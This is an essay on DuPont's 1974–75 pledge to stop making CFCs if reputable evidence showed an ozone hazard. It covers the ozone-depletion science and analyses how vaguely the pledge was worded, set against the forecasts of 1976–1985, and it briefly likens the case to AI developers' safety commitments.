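# DuPont's 1975 Pledge to Stop Making CFCs, and Whether Such Promises Bind Companies

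## CFCs, DuPont and the ozone warning of 1974

In 1974 and 1975 the American chemical company DuPont publicly promised to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) if sound evidence showed that they endangered health by damaging the ozone layer. DuPont made more of these gases than any other company and sold them under the name Freon. In March 1988, a few weeks after three US senators had reminded it of the promise, DuPont announced that it would phase them out. It is uncertain how much the promise influenced that decision. The question also bears on newer promises by developers of advanced artificial intelligence to hold back a model if they cannot contain its dangers.

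### The gases and their largest maker

CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. General Motors laboratories developed them as refrigerants in the 1920s. Their advantage was that they do not burn, react with very little, and are far less poisonous than refrigerants such as ammonia. Their inventor, Thomas Midgley, demonstrated this in 1930 by inhaling a lungful and blowing out a candle with it, according to Multinational Monitor (1990), a magazine critical of big companies.

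CFCs were first used in spray cans later, during the Second World War, when researchers at the US Department of Agriculture found that insecticide worked much better as a fine mist. CFCs became the standard gas for producing that mist, and by the early 1970s about half of US CFC output went into aerosols. The Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere (1975), a group of government agencies that studied the ozone question for five months, estimated that refrigeration and air conditioning used about another 28 percent. Most of the rest went into foams, solvents and fire extinguishers.

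Hair sprays, deodorants and other personal products accounted for 93 percent of the propellant that escaped into the air. Substitutes for many of these products, such as pump sprays, were already on sale. But industry representatives told the task force that they knew of no suitable alternative to CFCs for most refrigeration.

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, a history of DuPont's strategy on CFCs, put the company's share at more than half of US production capacity in the mid-1970s and nearly a quarter of the world's. The task force's US figure for 1973 is lower, at about 42 percent (500 million of 1,195 million pounds a year), with Allied Chemical next at 310 million pounds. DuPont was the largest US producer by either figure, and it was expanding while promising to stop making CFCs if it had to. A New Times magazine article included in the Nevada Assembly's *Assembly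 Environment & Public Resources Committee Minutes* (1975) describes a plant that DuPont was building in Corpus Christi, Texas, for more than $100 million. The plant was to double the company's Freon output by 1980.

### How an inert gas destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, which begins roughly 8 to 16 kilometers up and ends at about 50. This ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer.

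In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured traces of CFCs in the air and concluded that nearly all the gas ever released was still there. Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know where the gas would end up, and published their answer in *Nature* in June 1974.

Near the ground, they argued, nothing removes CFCs. The gases hardly dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out, and the sunlight that gets down to the lower atmosphere lacks the short wavelengths that could break them apart. Molina and Rowland calculated that a molecule might last 40 to 150 years. In that time it drifts upward. Between about 20 and 40 kilometers it meets harsher ultraviolet light, which knocks a chlorine atom loose, and the chlorine then goes through two reactions:

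Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the upper reaction, a chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen behind. In the lower one, a free oxygen atom pulls that atom away from the chlorine. Together, the reactions turn an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so it is free to repeat the process. The cycle stops when the chlorine picks up a hydrogen atom, usually from methane, and becomes hydrogen chloride. Some of the hydrogen chloride breaks up and releases the chlorine again. The rest sinks into the lower atmosphere, where rain removes it. An article of the period in Resources estimates that each chlorine atom destroys roughly 10,000 ozone molecules, which is why a trace gas could matter.

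The warning mainly concerned CFC-11 and CFC-12, which made up nearly all the CFC propellant in spray cans. Chemists call these compounds fully halogenated because they contain no hydrogen. A related refrigerant, CFC-22, has a hydrogen atom, so it reacts more readily in the lower atmosphere and less of it should reach the ozone layer. The task force was already suggesting it as a possible replacement in 1975.

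Schulz (1975), in *Synthetics, Latent Risks and Governmental Response*, a legal commentary on the affair, found two gaps in the observations. Nobody had yet observed sunlight breaking up CFCs in the stratosphere, and nobody had measured a substantial loss of ozone. Laboratory experiments supported both steps, and air sampling had confirmed the rest of the chain. This evidence was much stronger than speculation, but scientists could still discover something unexpected, such as a large natural source of chlorine that would make the CFC contribution trivial.

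### Why waiting for proof had a price

The task force estimated that CFCs had already destroyed between 0.5 and 1 percent of the ozone, and possibly as much as 2 percent. Even if all releases stopped immediately, the loss would grow for about a decade, to between 1.3 and 3 percent, because CFCs released in past years were still rising toward the ozone layer. Traces of the damage could last a century or more. If releases continued at the 1972 rate, the eventual loss would be about 7 percent. For each 1 percent of ozone lost, the task force expected some 6,000 extra cases a year of the more common, rarely fatal skin cancers among light-skinned Americans, with a range of 2,100 to 15,000.

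Measurements could not quickly establish whether CFCs were depleting ozone. Ozone levels vary naturally, by about 25 percent between seasons at middle latitudes, and they had risen by 5 to 10 percent between 1955 and 1970. The task force judged that only an average fall of 5 to 10 percent, lasting several years, could be reliably detected against this variation, and even then someone would have to show that CFCs had caused it.

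The total loss predicted at 1972 rates was 7 percent, which is within the range that scientists needed to see before they could be confident of any loss. A company or regulator that insisted on measured depletion before acting might have waited until most of the harm was done, and the harm would then have worsened for another ten years.

At the Nevada hearing in April 1975, a witness from DuPont's Freon division asked the state to wait two to three years while industry and government finished their studies. Manufacturers outside the Soviet bloc had already produced about 13.8 billion pounds of CFC-11 and CFC-12, including 1.7 billion in 1973 alone. Three more years at the 1973 rate would have added 5.1 billion pounds, more than a third of the total so far, and nearly all of it would eventually have reached the air.

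The task force drew a general rule from this. When a hazard takes decades to appear, a decision-maker should treat its predicted effects as though they were happening today once there is "reasonable assurance" that they will occur. The task force reasoned that a regulator can wait for a faulty machine or tainted food to injure someone, because acting then ends the harm. Stopping a slow hazard does not bring quick relief, and the people who enjoy the product are largely different from those who bear the risk. The task force also cautioned against reacting to poorly supported hypotheses, but it did not consider this hypothesis poorly supported, because even the most optimistic calculations then available left cause for concern.

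The chemical industry replied that the task force had prejudged the issue and that a chemical should be presumed innocent until proven guilty. The industry had some reason to worry, since a ban would hurt businesses immediately and the calculations depended on rates of mixing and reaction that nobody knew well. But presuming innocence assumes that delay harms no one but the accuser, and here it harmed others too. Schulz also objected to the task force's recommendation to wait for a National Academy of Sciences study, because that study would be another review of the literature with no new experiments. Schulz suspected that the recommendation was a compromise between agencies that wanted to act and agencies that did not.

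### Pressure from Washington, Oregon and Wisconsin

Raymond McCarthy, a DuPont executive, told Congress in 1974 that the theory that CFCs deplete ozone was "purely speculative", according to Multinational Monitor. The company also joined 18 other producers in funding outside research, at $3.75 to $5 million over three years, and warned that hasty rules would be costly. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, a DuPont spokesman said the industries directly concerned accounted for more than $8 billion a year and 200,000 jobs. In the same period, DuPont officials pledged to stop production if the research showed that CFCs were harmful.

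The campaign to ban CFC sprays had begun within months of the *Nature* paper. On November 20, 1974, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission to outlaw CFC propellants in aerosols. The commission refused by three votes to two on July 10, 1975, because the task force had advised waiting for the Academy, so the refusal mainly postponed a judgment on the science.

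In June 1975 Oregon became the first state to ban CFC spray cans, effective March 1977. Its legislators acted on a finding that the gases "may be destroying" the ozone layer, and that wording is still in the Oregon Revised Statutes' *Legislative findings* (2026). New York required warning labels, and about a dozen states considered their own bills.

The more alarming news for DuPont came from a customer, the Wisconsin firm Johnson Wax. It ranked fifth among American makers of aerosol sprays, according to a timeline in NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. On June 17, 1975, Johnson Wax announced that it had removed CFC propellants from its production lines. Its chief executive, Sam Johnson, was cautious about the science, saying the company's own scientists had confirmed that the hypothesis "may be possible". The firm, now called SC Johnson, still tells the story with some pride. An executive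 elsewhere in the industry accused Johnson of acting on emotion, but other consumer brands followed. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that these decisions put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk before any federal rule existed.

Irving Shapiro, who led DuPont during these events, became chairman and chief executive in 1974. The Los Angeles Times' *Irving Shapiro, 85; Top DuPont Exec, Lawyer* (2001) describes him as "the only lawyer" to have held the top post. Shapiro believed the board had picked him because it wanted someone who understood government. He thought the chemical industry did itself more harm than good by publicly fighting every environmental law, and that companies should help write the laws instead.

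No federal agency had authority over CFCs in car air conditioners or industrial uses, and the task force had urged Congress to close the gap with a law on toxic substances. In 1976 Shapiro sent Richard Heckert, a senior vice-president who later became chairman himself, to work with Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency on drafting that law. Shapiro thought the result was "a lot better" than an all-out fight would have produced.

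Maxwell and Briscoe describe DuPont as backing broad environmental laws while resisting particular rules on its own products. A promise to stop making CFCs if the evidence showed they were harmful fits that pattern, because it let DuPont oppose immediate restrictions and still present itself as willing to accept the findings. We can only infer from Shapiro's general approach whether he intended it that way.

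### The parts of a conditional pledge

A conditional pledge is a public promise to do a stated thing if a stated condition is met. It can specify some of its five parts precisely and omit others.

The trigger is the condition that, once met, makes the promised action due. The evidence standard is how strong the evidence must be before the trigger counts as met. This standard mattered a great deal in 1975, when everyone had much the same published science. For Sam Johnson and Oregon, it was enough that CFCs "may" harm the ozone layer, while the task force asked for reasonable assurance and the industry asked for proof.

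Somebody also has to judge whether the evidence is good enough to trigger the pledge, and unless the pledge names an outsider, that job tends to fall to the company that made it. The promised action can be unclear too. "Stop making CFCs" could mean an immediate halt or a phase-out over many years, and it could cover spray cans alone or refrigerants too. Finally, the pledge needs two deadlines, one for judging the evidence and one for acting on that judgment. Without the first, a company can keep calling for more research indefinitely.

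The task force's advice to the government was a recommendation rather than a pledge, but it had all five. The trigger was the danger to ozone that the task force had described. The evidence standard was confirmation of its assessment, and the judge was the National Academy of Sciences, which was due to report in less than a year. If the Academy agreed, federal agencies were to start writing rules restricting CFC-11 and CFC-12 to uses that did not release them into the air, except for topping up existing cooling equipment. The task force thought that such rules "could reasonably be effective" by January 1978. Even so, the federal ban began about nine months later, on October 15, 1978, and applied only to aerosols, according to the EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978).

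## What DuPont promised in 1974 and 1975

The best-known version of DuPont's pledge appeared in an advertisement that filled most of a page of The New York Times on June 30, 1975. "Should reputable evidence show that some fluorocarbons cause a health hazard" by depleting the ozone layer, the company wrote, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds." (Fluorocarbons was then the usual name for CFCs.) DuPont also argued that there was no hurry. It said that no experiment had yet shown that Freon depleted ozone, and that even if the theory was right, "no significant effect will occur during the three years needed to develop definitive information."

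Lubkin (1975) quoted these lines that October in *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere*, published in the magazine Physics Today. Some later writers cite the magazine for the pledge, but the lines come from the ad.

### Why some sources say 1974 and others 1975

DuPont made the promise at least twice. Doyle (1991), in *DuPont's Disgraceful Deeds*, dates the promise to 1974, when the company told Congress that there was no evidence of an ozone hazard, announced a three-year study, and pledged to stop production if such evidence turned up. A House subcommittee on public health held hearings on CFCs on December 11 and 12 of that year. The House Interstate and Foreign Commerce Committee published the record in 1975 as *Fluorocarbons, impact on health and environment*, so testimony from 1974 can have a 1975 citation date.

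Writers who date the pledge to 1975 usually mean the advertisement. The environmental group Greenpeace (1997) quotes the ad and does not mention Congress. *Du Pont*, a fuller copy of the Greenpeace paper, quotes a 1988 letter in which DuPont's chairman restated the pledge and also spoke of a "1975 commitment." Doyle's chronology mentions Congress but omits the promise in the 1975 ads, citing them only for their warning against "acting without the facts."

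Pop History Dig's *Applause for Du Pont?* also gives the date as 1974, but it draws on the same Friends of the Earth report as Doyle's article, so the two count as one source. Both paraphrase what DuPont told Congress, which leaves its exact words in 1974 uncertain.

Maxwell and Briscoe give a third wording, in which DuPont officials pledged to stop "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". They present this as a quotation and credit Lubkin, but Lubkin's article has the ad's wording, with "reputable" evidence and no mention of the environment. They may have put quotation marks around a paraphrase, or DuPont may have used similar words elsewhere, since the 1988 letter contains the phrase "threat to health", which is closer to their version than to the ad. The ad is the safer text to analyze, because Lubkin copied it within months.

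| Version | Trigger | Evidence standard | Judge | Promised action | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement to Congress, 1974, in Doyle's paraphrase | An ozone hazard | Evidence "is found" | None named | Stop production | None, though DuPont announced a three-year study |
| New York Times ad, June 30, 1975, quoted by Lubkin | A "health hazard" through ozone depletion | "Reputable evidence" shows it | None named | "Prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" | None, though DuPont put the research at three years |
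| Undated wording in Maxwell and Briscoe | A "significant threat to health or the environment" | "Credible research" demonstrates it | None named | Cease production of the suspect chemical | None, though DuPont asked for a delay of two to three years |

### What counted as evidence

The word "reputable" describes the source of the evidence but doesn't specify how strong it has to be. By June 1975 the ozone theory already had reputable support in the ordinary sense, since *Nature* had published it and at least five groups had run full calculations of the effect. Lubkin reports that their results agreed to within a factor of about two.

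So the evidence standard depends on what DuPont meant by "show". One clue is the ad's complaint that there was no experimental evidence of actual depletion. That complaint was accurate but narrow, because scientists had measured other effects that the theory predicted, though not lost ozone itself. Balloons and aircraft had found that CFCs became scarcer with height in the stratosphere, and Rowland found that these measurements agreed well with his predictions. Other flights had found that hydrogen chloride became more common with height, as it should if something there was releasing chlorine.

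If DuPont did require measured loss, its pledge was open to the task force's earlier objection to waiting for measurements. In July 1975, within weeks of the ad, a National Academy of Sciences panel also warned that by the time anyone measured a reduction directly, it would be too late to avoid worse long-term effects. But DuPont did not commit itself to this reading. The pledge refers to a "health hazard", which can exist before anyone has measured the damage.

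Others set much clearer standards in the same period. Schulz describes a 1975 Senate bill under which courts could presume a threat to health once someone had shown a more than negligible possibility of harm. The task force wanted reasonable assurance. In *The Future of Fluorocarbons*, a talk printed in a trade magazine in mid-1976, the DuPont propellant researcher Ward said the industry supported legislation requiring a finding of "probable harm" before any restriction. A federal appeals court had demanded proof from "events recorded and observed" in a case about lead in gasoline, though it later withdrew that opinion. DuPont's "show" is compatible with reasonable assurance, probable harm and observed damage, standards that could easily have been met years apart.

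Schulz also gives an example of how much depends on the person judging. A company was dumping mining waste that contained asbestos into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to Duluth and other towns. The trial judge appointed Arnold Brown, a pathologist at the Mayo Clinic, as an impartial expert. Brown gave two reasonable answers based on the same evidence. He testified that, as a scientist, he did not think it met the usual statistical standard, but as a physician, he thought the fibers should not be in the water.

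DuPont did not say whose answer would count, so in practice it kept the decision for itself. The obvious alternative was the National Academy of Sciences, which the task force had just chosen to judge its assessment. The industry did not oppose outside review in general, and the legislation Ward described would have appointed an agency to examine the research.

### What DuPont would stop, and when

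The ad's words "health hazard" left out other effects that scientists suspected, unless those effects also endangered human health. Lubkin's list includes lower crop yields, more cancer in livestock, disturbed ecosystems and a warmer climate. Maxwell and Briscoe's version includes the environment, but it requires a "significant" threat, and a company could use that word to dismiss a small risk spread over many people.

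No version of the promise included a number, although the task force had estimated both the ozone loss and the skin cancers it would cause. DuPont could have promised to stop making CFCs if the Academy predicted an eventual ozone loss above a certain percentage. People would have argued about the right percentage, but they could later have checked whether the prediction exceeded it.

DuPont wrote "some fluorocarbons" and "the offending compounds", which let it judge each gas separately. This made scientific sense because researchers expected CFC-22 to do less damage than CFC-11 and CFC-12. The wording also protected part of the business, since DuPont could give up its two most suspect products and keep selling CFC-22 without breaking its promise.

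Taken literally, DuPont's promise went further in one respect than the restrictions proposed by the government's expert task force. DuPont spoke of stopping production, with no exception for refrigeration, while the task force would have exempted sealed systems and existing cooling equipment.

DuPont's phrase "we are prepared to stop" was weaker than "we will stop". It expressed only readiness, and DuPont gave no date for stopping. The company could have closed its plants within weeks of accepting the evidence or cut output gradually over 20 years, and either might have counted as stopping.

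The ad's pledge also does not mention substitutes, although the industry knew of none for most refrigeration. If DuPont privately assumed that it would stop only once a replacement was ready, the date would depend on the speed of its own research. Someone reading the newspaper in 1975 would not have known about such a condition. DuPont did not say whether the pledge covered foreign plants and exports, but "stop production" has no geographical limit, so the natural reading includes them.

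### The case for waiting three years

DuPont wanted legislators and regulators to hold off for two or three years while research continued. The obvious objection was that the theory might turn out to be right, and the pledge let DuPont reply that it would then stop making the gases. This made waiting look brief and safe.

This also depended on the pause doing little harm. Ward estimated in 1976 that if governments waited until 1978 and the theory was correct, worldwide use of CFCs in the meantime would destroy at most an extra 0.5 percent of the ozone. The loss would peak in the mid-1980s, and the ozone would then recover. American spray cans alone would account for just over 0.1 percent. Ward compared this to moving about eight miles south, since people nearer the equator already live under less ozone, and called the effect insignificant.

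The comparison is fair for one person but misleading for a population. The task force estimated that a lasting 0.5 percent ozone loss would cause about 3,000 extra skin cancers a year among light-skinned Americans, and a lasting 0.1 percent loss about 600. The delay would have caused fewer, because the loss was supposed to be temporary and these cancers follow years of exposure. Still, Ward conflated undetectable changes with harmless ones, and a change in ozone too small for instruments to detect can make hundreds of people ill.

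DuPont was still giving a similar reason in 1986, when it wrote in a position statement that the theory predicted depletion "only gradually over a long period". The theory did predict this, but the task force had treated the slowness as a reason to act early.

The task force thought restrictions could take effect by January 1978, and DuPont wanted to postpone decisions until research finished at about the same time. Ward said that the federal recommendations of 1975 were in "close agreement" with the industry's about what research was necessary. But DuPont and the task force disagreed about what should happen if the results were unclear. The task force would have restricted CFCs unless new evidence removed the cause for concern, while DuPont would have kept making them unless new evidence confirmed it. Since the science was likely to remain uncertain in 1978, this difference mattered more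 than the length of the delay.

Rowland objected to the industry's position on similar grounds, pointing out that the manufacturers had no data to support their own hypothesis that releasing these gases was safe.

### The research program and the warnings about jobs

DuPont could wait for results from the industry's research program. The Manufacturing Chemists Association, a trade group, ran the program for the 19 producers through a technical panel headed by Frank Bower of DuPont. Lubkin reports that the panel would commit $1 million to $1.2 million by the end of 1975 and slightly more in each of the next two years. Ward later gave higher figures of more than $1.5 million for 1975 and more than $5 million over three years.

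Even $5 million comes to an average of less than $90,000 a year per company. The federal government spent $14.2 million on related stratospheric research in fiscal year 1975, and DuPont was building a CFC plant in Texas for more than $100 million.

The panel paid for relevant work: laboratory measurements of reaction rates, tests of the computer models, and an instrument that would fly into the stratosphere to measure chlorine and chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone. Finding chlorine monoxide there in the predicted amounts would have greatly strengthened the case against CFCs, so a company that only wanted to keep the question open would have had little reason to pay for the instrument.

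DuPont combined the promise and the research with warnings about the economy. According to Maxwell and Briscoe's references, the estimate of $8 billion a year and 200,000 jobs comes from a March 1975 article in the financial weekly Barron's. Its headline compared people worried about ozone to Chicken Little, the children's story character who thinks the sky is falling. The estimate covers all the industries directly concerned with CFCs, so it is a poor guide to the cost of banning spray cans alone.

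DuPont warned that even limited restrictions would seriously damage the economy, while also saying it was prepared to stop production altogether. Both statements could have been sincere if the company thought the evidence would never require it to stop. But the higher DuPont put the economic cost of giving up CFCs, the less reason the public had to believe it would do so voluntarily.

### How people received the ads

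The June 30 ad was part of a larger campaign. Pop History Dig describes double-page ads in newspapers and magazines that year in which DuPont called it "irresponsible" to alarm consumers or pass restrictive laws without the facts. *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, an article by the environmental campaign group EIA, quotes a full-page ad headlined "You Want the Ozone Question Answered One Way or Another. So Does DuPont." In it, DuPont called for more facts before "a valuable industry is hypothesized out of existence".

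On July 14, two weeks after the New York Times ad, the trade paper Advertising Age ran an article headlined "Fluorocarbon Ads, Proposal Under Attack". Maxwell and Briscoe say that DuPont's public relations effort was well financed but that the company was losing anyway, as consumer brands dropped CFC sprays faster than governments could act. There is no sign that the pledge influenced the Consumer Product Safety Commission when it refused to ban the sprays that July.

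### Whether DuPont meant it

Critics have mostly treated the pledge as a tactic. Doyle accuses DuPont of "orchestrating a political campaign to forestall regulation". Greenpeace lists the ad under "deny", the first stage of what it calls DuPont's corporate strategy. Both were campaigners writing in the 1990s, when they knew how long DuPont had taken to act. Greenpeace also gets some of the history wrong, calling DuPont the inventor of CFCs when they came from General Motors.

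Still, some evidence from 1975 supports them. The ad appeared in June, less than two weeks after Johnson Wax gave up CFC sprays and in the same month as the task force's report and Oregon's ban. DuPont needed to reassure its remaining customers. According to Doyle, it was also accusing the task force of "proposing restrictions before scientific evidence is available", although the task force had spent five months reviewing that evidence. And the company was still building its new plant in Texas. But the timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because DuPont had already made the promise to Congress in 1974.

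The case that DuPont was sincere begins with research the industry funded before the ozone theory. Ward says that manufacturers had been paying since about 1970 for studies of what happened to CFCs in the environment. The studies covered their build-up in the air, their effect on smog, and whether ultraviolet light could break them down. Early in 1974 the manufacturers wrongly expected any chlorine released high in the atmosphere to return harmlessly to the oceans.

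DuPont also had scientific reasons to expect the predictions to change. Soon after the theory came out, a new measurement of one reaction rate raised the predicted ozone loss by a factor of about 1.4. Measurements of two other rates then cut it roughly in half. Rowland thought the changes nearly canceled out and stood by a forecast of 7 to 13 percent. A DuPont chemist could reasonably have expected, from the same revisions, that the next one would lower the prediction further.

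DuPont's search for substitutes is harder to interpret. Doyle, a critic of the company, says that it began as early as 1975 and cost $3 million to $4 million a year in the late 1970s. DuPont tried CFC-22 and a related gas, 142b, as propellants. According to Ward, by mid-1976 it had formulated all the major kinds of aerosol product with them, although 142b was flammable. DuPont may have done this work because it thought it might have to keep its promise, or because it expected a ban or expected more customers to give up CFCs, as Johnson Wax had. Ward called the work a "contingency plan", which fits either motive.

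DuPont did not let anyone else judge the evidence, and that counts against it more than the timing of the ad does. If its managers were confident that research would clear CFCs, they could have agreed to accept the Academy's verdict with little apparent risk, but they kept the decision for themselves. They probably meant the promise, did not expect to have to keep it, and saw no reason to let anyone else decide when it applied. Ward's 1976 talk is consistent with that. He said the alternative propellants were there in case "creditable scientific evidence" made restrictions necessary, but DuPont saw no good reason yet to move away from CFC-11 and CFC-12.

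## How the evidence was judged from 1976 to 1987

DuPont had left itself to decide when the evidence was good enough. The first real test came on September 13, 1976, when the National Academy of Sciences released the two reports on CFCs that the federal task force had advised the government to wait for. According to *The 1976 Reports of the National Academy of Sciences* (1977), a panel on atmospheric chemistry wrote the report on ozone loss, and its parent committee wrote the one on environmental effects.

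The scientists had no measured loss of ozone to work from, so they used laboratory experiments and computer models to calculate what would happen if people kept releasing CFCs at the 1973 rate. Resources' *Aerosol Sprays* reports their estimate as an eventual loss of 2 to 20 percent of the ozone, with a best estimate of about 7 percent. The loss would start at about 0.1 percent a year and reach 3.5 percent after 50 years.

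The task force had also estimated an ozone loss of about 7 percent, which by its rule of thumb meant some 42,000 extra skin cancers a year among light-skinned Americans. The Academy was a reputable source, and even the low end of its range was a loss. If a forecast can "show" a health hazard, the Academy's September 1976 report arguably met the condition in DuPont's 1975 advertisement.

DuPont disagreed. It later explained that its position in the late 1970s and early 1980s was that further regulation should wait for research findings.

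### The spray-can ban of 1978

The government acted on the forecast. In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to direct the EPA to sponsor more research and to regulate unreasonable dangers to the ozone layer, according to *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons*, a 1981 article by Rabin, a law professor who had recently worked at the agency. In 1978 the EPA, the Food and Drug Administration and the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned nonessential CFC sprays. The commission had refused to ban them in 1975. The Academy had issued its report since then, though nobody had detected any loss of ozone.

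DuPont thought the government had acted on too little evidence. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the view inside the company was that environmental activists had grossly distorted public perceptions, and that regulators had followed those perceptions instead of the facts.

The ban is only partial evidence that DuPont's condition was met, because regulators also weighed costs, and giving up CFC sprays cost little. Almost every American company had switched before the ban, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands also passed bans, while most of Europe kept using CFCs in sprays. So the agencies judged the forecast good enough to end a use that people could easily do without, but not good enough to end the use of CFCs in refrigeration. DuPont's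 promise, however, depended only on whether the evidence showed a hazard, and it made no exception for uses that were costly to give up.

World production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell by 17 percent between 1974 and 1978, from about 851,000 to 709,000 metric tons a year, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Environmental Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion and its Impact* (1980). Production fell because fewer sprays used CFCs. DuPont later cited this decline as a reason why waiting had been safe, although it had resisted the boycotts and bans that caused it.

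### 1979: a worse forecast and no detected loss

The forecasts then got much worse. In December 1979 the Academy estimated that releases at the 1977 rate would eventually destroy 16.5 percent of the ozone. Rabin gives the 95 percent confidence range as 5 to 28 percent. He reports that half the loss would come within 35 years, while Jacobs (1980) gives 30 years in *New assessments of ozone depletion*. If releases kept growing by 7 percent a year, the Academy estimated a 75 percent chance that the eventual loss would exceed 30 percent.

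It also raised the estimate of harm, to about a 4 percent increase in common skin cancers for each 1 percent of ozone lost. A loss of 16.5 percent would mean several hundred thousand more cases of these cancers in the United States, and several thousand more cases a year of melanoma, which is often fatal.

A UNEP committee with delegates from 11 countries had met in Paris that November and made nearly the same forecast, about 15 percent. The industry's trade association also took part. The delegates disagreed about how far to trust the models, and Jacobs reports that a British government study questioned the significance of such estimates.

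DuPont replied that year, as quoted in Greenpeace's *Du Pont*, that "no ozone depletion has ever been detected" and that all the depletion figures rested on "a series of uncertain projections."

Both statements were accurate. But the UNEP committee had also calculated that the smallest man-made trend the world's monitoring stations could detect was 3 to 6 percent. According to the models, CFCs should have destroyed only about 2 percent of the ozone by then. The stations should therefore have detected no loss in 1979 whether the theory was right or wrong, so the lack of a detected loss was not evidence either way.

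The condition in DuPont's 1975 pledge was more clearly met in December 1979 than three years earlier, because the Academy had confirmed its finding with a higher estimate of ozone loss and a range that was still well above zero. But when the EPA proposed in October 1980 to freeze CFC production at current levels, with deeper cuts once other countries joined in, DuPont and other companies formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose the plan.

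The opponents' one good argument was that the United States accounted for only about a third of world emissions. The EPA itself calculated that an immediate 70 percent cut in American emissions would lower the eventual ozone loss only from 32 to 26 percent if no other country acted. This was a reason to want a treaty, but it had less bearing on DuPont's pledge, which did not depend on anyone else stopping.

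### Why a measured loss comes late

According to Rabin, the industry's position in 1980 and 1981 was that governments should do nothing until someone had measured a significant loss of ozone. This is a much stricter standard than the 1975 wording, "reputable evidence", which a forecast by a respected scientific body can meet before any loss has been measured.

The stricter standard also meant that any answer about CFCs would come late, as an Academy panel had warned in July 1975. The Academy forecast in 1976 that ozone loss would take about 50 years to reach 3.5 percent, which was barely within the range that the UNEP committee thought detectable. Someone who insisted on measurement could have waited until the 2020s, and the loss would then have kept worsening for about ten more years.

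The industry answered that detection was getting better. *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory* (1981) set out this argument for the UNEP committee. It came from the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the renamed trade group that ran the industry's research program. Three teams, from DuPont, Princeton and the University of Wisconsin, had analyzed ozone readings from ground stations for the 1970s, using statistics to filter out natural swings. DuPont's team found a rise of 1.0 percent over the decade, plus or minus 1.2 percentage points. The other two also found slight rises, with similar margins of error.

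The association concluded that analysts could now detect a trend of 1 to 2 percent per decade. It called this an "early warning system" and said that it "allows regulatory decisions to be delayed". Regulators could hold off until scientists either measured a significant loss or understood the atmosphere well enough to predict one with confidence. (The paper ends with the initials RLMcC, perhaps those of Raymond McCarthy, the DuPont executive who had called the theory "purely speculative" in 1974.)

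This was a serious argument against the Academy's 1979 models, which implied that 2.1 percent of the ozone had already been lost. The new analysis should have detected a loss that large, and it didn't. But chemists had revised the models by then, and the new versions put the loss through 1980 at only 0.5 to 0.8 percent, which was too small to detect. The Academy's 1976 forecast was for a loss of about 1 percent in the first decade, at the limit of what the system could detect.

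The system had two other weaknesses. First, it tracked the total amount of ozone overhead, which could mislead. Cicerone described how in *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, an appendix to the Academy's 1982 report. Exhaust from ordinary jets may create ozone in the lower atmosphere. One group had calculated that growing air traffic could have added 1.5 percent to the total over the northern hemisphere between 1970 and 1980, enough to hide an equal loss in the stratosphere.

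The theory also predicted that the damage would be greatest about 40 kilometers up, where there is relatively little ozone. In 1981 a scientist reported satellite readings showing that ozone at that height fell nearly 9 percent between 1971 and 1977. The result was inconclusive because researchers doubted the instrument's stability. Still, by 1981 "no depletion detected" was accurate only for total ozone.

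### The forecasts fall

DuPont's case was strongest from 1981 to 1984, when predicted ozone losses fell steeply. The main forecasts all assumed that CFC releases would stay constant.

| Forecast | Releases held at | Eventual ozone loss | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academy, September 1976 | 1973 rate | 2–20%, best estimate about 7% | Resources |
| UNEP committee, November 1979 | 1977 rate | About 15% | UNEP |
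| Academy, December 1979 | 1977 rate | 16.5%, give or take 11.5 points | Rabin |
| Industry panel, October 1981 | Mid-1970s rate | 5–7% | Chemical Manufacturers Association |
| Academy, 1982 (appendix) | 1975 rate | Perhaps 6% | Cicerone |
| Academy, 1984 | Constant rate | 2–4% | Johnston and colleagues |
| International assessment, 1985 | 1980 rate | 5–9% | Johnston and colleagues |

Maxwell and Briscoe attribute the figure of 2 to 4 percent to Academy reports of 1982 and 1983, but the 1982 attribution conflicts with Cicerone's appendix. In *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, the modeling chapter of the 1985 international assessment, Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues attribute the figure to the Academy's 1984 report, and they are probably right.

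Johnston and colleagues also describe how one group, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, repeatedly recalculated the ozone loss expected if releases stayed at the 1974 rate, as understanding of the chemistry changed. The group predicted a loss of 14 percent in 1975, 7 percent in 1977, 19 percent in 1979, 5 percent in 1981, 4 percent in 1984 and 7 percent in 1985. Because the estimates changed so much, an executive who had followed them for those ten years had some excuse for waiting for further results.

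Most of the swings in predicted ozone loss since 1977 came from revised estimates of hydroxyl, a reactive fragment of water. Hydroxyl frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride, a compound in which chlorine is harmless to ozone, so a model with more hydroxyl predicts more damage from CFCs. Around 1980, laboratories found that several reactions remove hydroxyl faster than chemists had thought, which lowered both the amount of hydroxyl in the models and the predicted ozone loss. The reactions by which chlorine destroys ozone had not changed. Cicerone wrote that field measurements had supported every element of Molina and Rowland's hypothesis, which had "withstood over seven years of reexamination", and that only the size of the effect was in doubt.

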